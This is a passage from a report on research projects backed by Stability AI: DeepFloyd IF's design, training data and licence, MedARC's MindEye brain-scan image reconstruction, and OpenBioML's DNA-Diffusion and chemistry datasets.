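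That is one picture, but IF's design gives some reason to expect such mistakes. T5 processes words and pieces of words, not letters, so IF had to learn most of its spelling from pictures. The base model's picture is also very small. Willison's sentence has 21 characters, including spaces. On a single line across a sign half as wide as the picture, each character would be about one and a half pixels wide. The enlarging models must then reconstruct the letters from that blur and the encoded prompt. DeepFloyd's own example was easier because it had only three words.

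### The training data

The main dataset, LAION-A, had about one billion pairs of images and captions, drawn from the roughly 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. Its makers kept the more attractive images and removed near-duplicates, watermarked pictures and sexual content. A few internal datasets brought the total to 1.2 billion pairs, according to the model card in Stability AI's *DeepFloyd LICENSE AGREEMENT*. DeepFloyd warned there that IF often defaults to white and Western culture and works much worse in languages other than English.

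In December 2023, eight months after IF's release, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. LAION took its datasets down (Fortune, 2023). In August 2024, after working with child-protection organisations, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). The cleaning removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*.

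None of this changed IF, because its published models date from June 2, 2023, and removing links from a dataset doesn't affect a model already trained on it. It is unclear how many of the links, if any, were in LAION-A. A random billion pairs from LAION-5B would contain about 380 of them. The filter for sexual content should have lowered that number, but there doesn't seem to be a public audit.

PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) adds that the Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and that Runway, a partner of Stability, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. The recommendation as PetaPixel describes it would also cover IF, which stayed online, but the original advice may have been narrower.

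### How open was it?

The Decoder's *DeepFloyd IF is a crazy good text-to-image model* called IF open source in its headline. Anyone could download the first two stages after accepting a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. This restriction also covered the pictures IF produced. Stability could end the licence at any time by giving notice.

DeepFloyd held back the third stage, a 700-million-parameter model, and suggested using Stability's existing upscaler instead. That upscaler works on latents, so people who used it were not using pixel diffusion at every stage.

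Stability said it intended to release IF fully as open source after collecting feedback, and DeepFloyd listed the third stage as coming "soon", but neither happened. A user asked "Where is IF-III?" on Hugging Face's *DeepFloyd/IF-I-L-v1.0* page, and the question was still open eight months later. Hugging Face's *DeepFloyd* page had no third stage in June 2026. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepFloyd* entry, from spring 2026, lists the same research licence and no training code.

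The DeepFloyd team could not have loosened the licence without Stability's agreement, because Stability held the copyright. This left IF in a worse position than trlX when the funding ended, since any company could take over trlX and build on it but needed Stability's permission to use IF in a product.

### What followed

IF was useful for research that needed direct access to pixels. The best example is *Visual Anagrams* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2023), which presents a method for making optical illusions that show one thing upright and another when turned. At every step, the method estimates the noise in the upright picture using one prompt and in the turned picture using another. It then turns the second estimate back, averages the two and removes some of the noise.

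An earlier version by Matthew Tancik used Stable Diffusion, which works on a grid of latents that each stand for a block of pixels. Turning the grid moves each block but doesn't turn the pixels inside it, so straight lines came out thatched. IF avoids this because it works directly on pixels. On an automatic measure of how well the worse of the two views matched its prompt, the top 5% of Geng and colleagues' pictures scored at least 0.326, compared with 0.309 for Tancik's method. Geng and colleagues had also changed how they combined the estimates, so the thatched lines are better evidence for using pixels than the scores are.

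This advantage has since shrunk. Gao and Jia (2026), in *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis*, criticise the pixel-based methods for requiring a lot of computation and producing low-resolution pictures. Their method uses SDXL-Turbo, a latent model that needs only four denoising steps. The method corrects the picture's structure at each step, then decodes the final latent in both orientations and averages the results. Gao and Jia report better pictures in much less time.

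Later image models kept the use of large language models as text encoders more than they kept working directly on pixels. Stability's Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, including T5-XXL, according to the model page quoted in ai92blog's *Stable Diffusion 3 on Colab (Run the Full model without quantization)* (2024). PixArt, another latent model, also uses T5. IF may have encouraged this, but the Imagen paper had described the idea a year earlier. T5-XXL still needs a lot of memory, which makes Stable Diffusion 3 hard to run on a GPU with less than 24 GB.

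Developers have also trained image models specifically to render text. Sber, the Russian company whose teams worked on ruDALL-E, trained its Kandinsky generator on more than 10 million images containing Russian text, as www1.ru's *Now speaks Russian* (2025) reported. It then fine-tuned the model on examples that designers and artists had chosen and checked.

Neither Stability nor the team seems to have announced the end of DeepFloyd, and it is unclear where most of the six creators went. The last recorded change to the code came on April 14, 2024, about three weeks after Mostaque resigned. People still use the model. By April 2026, a copy on the commercial hosting service Replicate (*andreasjansson / deepfloyd-if*) had been run two million times. In June, the largest base model was still getting about 16,800 downloads a month from Hugging Face.

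## MedARC and OpenBioML: medical and biological research

MedARC and OpenBioML used diffusion models for scientific research. MedARC's best-known project reconstructs what a person in a brain scanner is looking at, and OpenBioML's best-known project generates short stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular cells.

Tanishq Abraham founded MedARC, short for Medical AI Research Center, in early 2023. Jeremy Howard, known for the free fast.ai courses in deep learning, was an adviser, according to Stability AI's *Celebrating One Year of MedARC*. Abraham joined Stability full-time that August. Paul Scotti took over MedARC's brain imaging work full-time in November, and Griffin Adams, who had just finished a doctorate at Columbia, began leading its work on clinical text in January 2024.

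The first paper on MindEye, the system that volunteers had started building on LAION's Discord server, came out in May 2023. The group therefore did much of its best-known work before either of its leaders worked full-time for Stability, although it was already using Stability's GPUs.

### From a brain scan to a picture

MindEye relies on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI scans. Researchers showed eight people thousands of photographs from COCO, for three seconds each, over 30 to 40 hours of scanning per person. fMRI measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels.

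In *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye*, Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each of four participants. They trained each model on about 25,000 viewings and tested it on 982 pictures that were not in its training data.

A large network first converts the voxels into the form that CLIP uses for pictures, which is 257 lists of 768 numbers. This network has 940 million parameters, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. It learns by matching scans with pictures in small batches. For scan i, the basic loss is

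−log [ exp(p_i · t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(p_i · t_j / τ) ]

Here p_i is the network's output for scan i, t_j is CLIP's vector for picture j, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The product p · t is larger when the two vectors point in more similar directions, so the loss falls when a scan matches its own picture better than it matches the others in the batch.

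MindEye also trains in the opposite direction, by finding the right scan for each picture. Training in both directions instead of one raised one of the two matching scores from 24% to 84%. Blending pairs of scans early in training, which gives the network more varied examples, added about five points to both scores.

An image generator still can't use the output, because the loss depends only on the output's direction and the numbers end up in a different region from those CLIP produces for real pictures. MindEye corrects this with a diffusion prior, a small diffusion model that uses the scan to produce numbers like those CLIP would have produced.

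The team needed separate branches for matching and drawing. When they trained a single output to do both, one of the matching scores fell to 13%.

Versatile Diffusion, a published image generator, then generates 16 pictures from the corrected numbers. The software keeps the one that best fits the scan, without using the original photograph. Another network predicts a Stable Diffusion latent directly from the voxels. This latent decodes to a blurry picture with roughly the right colours in the right places. The generator starts from a noisy version of that picture instead of from pure noise, which raised the pixel correlation between the generated picture and the photograph from 0.194 to 0.309.

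Training all this for one participant took less than 18 hours on a single A100. The four final models needed less than 72 GPU-hours in total, which many university labs could have managed. Stability's cluster probably mattered more for the many experiments that led to them.

### How much the scans reveal

Given a scan and 300 candidate pictures, MindEye found the exact picture more than 90% of the time, and it was as accurate at finding the right scan for a picture. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time, and earlier methods succeeded less than 50% of the time. For one participant, Scotti and colleagues used all 982 test pictures as candidates, and MindEye still found the right one 93.2% of the time, even though more than a dozen of the pictures showed zebras. The scans must therefore contain information about the particular photograph and not just its subject.

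The reconstructed images are harder to judge. In the usual test, software checks whether the original photograph is more similar to its own reconstruction than to another chosen at random. MindEye passed 93.8% of the time when the comparison used features from the Inception network and 94.1% with features from CLIP. Brain-Diffuser, the best previous system, scored 87.2% and 91.5%.

This is a lenient test, because guessing scores 50% and the random alternative usually looks quite different from the original. If the original shows a zebra, an image of a different zebra will easily match it better than an image of a pizza. Versatile Diffusion also produces a convincing photograph whatever the scan contains, so a viewer can't tell which details came from the brain and which the generator filled in. The matching scores are better evidence of what the scans contain.

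### MindEye2 and the one-hour scan

MindEye needed up to 40 hours of scans from each person, and a model trained on one person didn't work on another. *MindEye2* (Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by sharing most of the model between people.

Each person has their own first layer, which turns their 13,000 to 18,000 voxels into 4,096 numbers. This layer is linear, with a penalty on large weights to stop it from fitting noise. The rest of the model is the same for all participants. The team trained the model on seven people together, then fine-tuned it on an eighth using as little as one hour of scans, or 750 viewings.

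With MindEye2, a new participant could look at a different set of photographs from earlier participants, because the training compares each person's scans with CLIP's representation of the pictures that person saw. Older methods of aligning brain activity across people usually required everyone to look at the same pictures.

The team also replaced the image generator with Stable Diffusion XL and fine-tuned it to generate images from CLIP's numbers instead of text. Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann, two of Stable Diffusion's original developers, provided technical help, so Stability gave MedARC expertise as well as computers.

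The table gives averages for the four participants who completed all 40 sessions. Scotti and colleagues recalculated MindEye's scores on the complete dataset, so these scores differ from those in the first paper.

| Test | MindEye, 40 hours | MindEye2, 40 hours | MindEye2, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the picture for a scan, out of 300 | 84.1% | 98.3% | 57.4% |
| Finding the scan for a picture, out of 300 | 90.0% | 98.8% | 79.0% |
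| Two-way test, Inception | 94.6% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Two-way test, CLIP | 93.3% | 93.0% | 79.2% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.195 |

A coding error swapped the two matching scores in earlier versions of the paper. With the scores corrected, the one-hour model looks worse at finding pictures and better at finding scans.

With one hour of scanning, the model does far better than chance, but its error rate on the Inception test is about four times as high as with 40 hours. The MindEye2 paper describes the one-hour model as about as good as a single-person model trained on 40 times the data. That roughly holds against a 2023 method by Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto, which scored 83.8% and 82.1% on the two-way tests with the full data, but not against the original MindEye.

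Sharing the model helped most when data was scarce. Models trained from scratch on 10 or 30 minutes of scans were unstable and may have produced similar nonsensical images for every scan. These images still scored well on SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity, so SSIM scores in this field deserve little weight. MindEye2's final step redraws a distorted first image using a caption predicted from the scan. Raters preferred the redrawn version 72% of the time, but the distorted one scored higher on several automatic measures.

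Scotti and colleagues suggest that the method could eventually help doctors assess patients or communicate with people who are conscious but unable to move. However, they tested it only on participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, so even the "new" person came from the same study as the other seven. The scores also depend on averaging three viewings of each test picture, which gives a cleaner signal than a single viewing.

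The method needs a cooperative subject, because it fails if the person moves their head slightly or thinks about something else. It has worked only on everyday scenes like those in COCO, and other kinds of pictures would probably need more scans or a different generator.

### Other medical work, and Sophont

MedARC also contributed to two chest X-ray projects at Stanford. RoentGen is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to generate X-rays, and Stability AI described it as one of the first demonstrations that such synthetic images can improve other medical models. CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model, interprets X-rays and answers in text. Stability AI reported that it beat earlier general and medical models on a variety of tasks. MedARC also tested open language models on medical questions and was surprised to find that some outperformed the first version of Med-PaLM, Google's private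 medical model. The team added its tests to a public evaluation library so that others could repeat them.

After Stability closed the shared cluster, MedARC needed another source of compute. Abraham and Scotti founded Sophont, a medical AI company, in 2025, with Abraham as chief executive and Scotti as chief technology officer. Sophont now handles MedARC's funding, infrastructure and commercial partnerships. Volunteers can use its cloud computers for free and can earn co-authorship of papers.

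MedARC calls itself both Sophont's research collective and its "independent R&D forum", descriptions that are as hard to reconcile as those of CarperAI were. In practice, MedARC is better off than before because the people who run it also run Sophont, which funds it. But its volunteers still depend on a single start-up for their GPUs.

API Evangelist's *Sophont* lists the company's open work with MedARC as of July 2026. This work includes OpenMidnight, a model for analysing images of tissue, and Medmarks, a set of tests for models that work with clinical text. It also includes CortexMAE, a model of fMRI data, and Brainmarks, which tests how well software can use brain scans to work out what people are seeing. Much of this continues plans from the Stability period, when MedARC was testing medical language models and had begun work on a general fMRI model.

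### OpenBioML's plans

OpenBioML launched in autumn 2022 with three projects. DNA-Diffusion would generate regulatory DNA, LibreFold would study software that predicts the shapes of proteins, and BioLM would train language models on biological and chemical sequences. Niccolò Zanichelli, a computer science undergraduate at the University of Parma, was one of the lead researchers. In TechCrunch's *Stability AI backs effort to bring machine learning to biomed*, Zanichelli said that much computational biology was already open but single labs rarely had enough computing power. Zanichelli estimated that Stability's cluster could eventually train ten systems like AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, at the same time.

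TechCrunch also raised concerns about Stability, which had let people use Stable Diffusion however they liked, including for pornography and deepfakes of celebrities. It warned about bias in medical AI too, citing models of suicide risk that worked well for white and Asian patients but poorly for Black patients. It called OpenBioML's first projects "safer territory" and didn't discuss whether open biology models could help someone make a weapon. Emad Mostaque didn't answer the criticism directly. The closest he came was to say that Stability might commercialise the technology once it was "advanced enough and safe enough".

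### DNA-Diffusion

Almost every cell in a person's body has the same DNA, but a liver cell and a blood cell use different genes. Regulatory elements are stretches of DNA that help control which genes are active in each type of cell. Researchers who could design new ones might be able to make a gene therapy work only in the cells that need it.

A 200-letter DNA sequence, the length that DNA-Diffusion generates, has 4^200 possible versions, or about 10^120, which is far too many to try. The team, led by Luca Pinello's lab, therefore trained a diffusion model on natural examples from three cell types. They chose the examples using data on which parts of the DNA were accessible. Cells pack away much of their DNA, and the regulatory elements in use tend to lie in the open stretches, where proteins can attach to them.

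The method resembles image generation. Four numbers represent each position, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, so a sequence becomes a 4-by-200 grid, like a very small picture. To design a new sequence, a researcher chooses the cell type, has the model turn noise into a finished grid, and reads the letter with the highest number at each position.

The more ambitious launch plan was to let users type requests, such as one for a sequence that activates a gene "in liver and heart, but not in brain". The published model takes a cell type instead of a sentence, which is much less flexible but easier to test.

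*DNA-Diffusion* appeared as a workshop paper at the ICLR conference in 2024. Its evidence came largely from other models, which predicted whether the sequences would be accessible and would activate genes. The team then tested 5,850 sequences in three human cell lines using STARR-seq. In this technique, an active sequence causes the cell to make RNA copies of it, so counting the copies shows how active it is. According to the Broad Institute's *AI generates short DNA sequences that show promise for gene therapies*, the designs worked in specific cell types, and the model beat other methods at combining activity, specificity and variety.

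STARR-seq measures a sequence away from its normal place in the genome, so the team also tested 100 sequences, 60 of them from DNA-Diffusion, at the natural location of the gene AXIN2 in a leukaemia cell line. AXIN2 protects against chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and is often switched off in patients' B cells, a type of white blood cell. Many of the synthetic sequences switched the gene on more strongly than natural ones did. Of the synthetic sequences, only those designed for B cells worked.

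This is the strongest laboratory result from any OpenBioML project, but it is far from a treatment. Turning on a protective gene in cultured cells doesn't show that the cancer would stop growing, and the team hasn't yet combined the sequences with a way of delivering them to a patient's cells. Pinello hopes to deliver them with gene editors or modified viruses.

*Nature Genetics* published the work on December 23, 2025, more than three years after the launch. The Broad Institute lists the National Institutes of Health and two hospital awards as sources of funding, but not Stability. The code started from an OpenBioML template but now belongs to Pinello's lab, which last changed it in August 2025, according to a record Ecosyste.ms copied that September.

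Other researchers have improved the model. Liu and Ghods (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Transformers for Designing Synthetic Regulatory Elements*, replaced its network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Their version trains faster and memorises less of its training data, with the share of memorised sequences falling from 5.3% to 1.7%. This matters because the model is meant to design new sequences rather than copy natural DNA.

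### Proteins and chemistry

Zanichelli thought LibreFold would produce results sooner, probably releasing its first models or datasets within a month or two, though possibly much later. OpenBioML set up a Hugging Face page, *LibreFold_AF2_reproduction*, with a licence that allows commercial use. The page had no likes or discussions when someone copied it, and it is unclear whether the team ever finished training a model. LibreFold doesn't seem to have published its own paper.

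BioLM's plans for proteins also seem to have stalled. OpenBioML's *Protein language models scaling laws* describes a project to work out how the best size and training data for a protein model change as compute increases, then release a set of models trained accordingly. The code is public, but there is no sign that OpenBioML released the models.

The chemistry work got further. In February 2023, volunteers started ChemNLP, a project to build a large chemistry dataset and train language models on it. Ecosyste.ms' *ChemNLP project* lists the last change to the code as April 21, 2025, but its copy of the record is from later that week, so it would not show more recent changes.

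A month later, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) released *ChemPile*, a chemistry dataset with more than 75 billion tokens, over twice as many as the largest chemistry training set they compared it with. ChemPile very probably grew out of ChemNLP. Two of its authors, Michael Pieler and Jack Butler, appear to match the accounts "MicPie" and "jack-butler" that made the latest changes on OpenBioML's Hugging Face page.

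More than half of ChemPile consists of scientific tables that the team turned into text. Chemists wrote templates that could turn a row giving a molecule's name and solubility into a sentence, or into a question asking for a molecule with that solubility. The dataset also includes the same molecules in several notations. Mirza and colleagues found that existing language software captured the similarity between molecules much better from their standard chemical names than from SMILES, the compact notation that chemists usually give to computers. ChemPile fulfils the first half of ChemNLP's plan, which was to build a dataset and then train a chemistry model.

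OpenBioML looks inactive. When the available copy of its Hugging Face page was saved, the page had not changed for almost two years, though nobody seems to have announced that the group had closed. Pinello's lab has continued the DNA work, and Kevin Jablonka's group in Jena, Germany, helped lead ChemPile.
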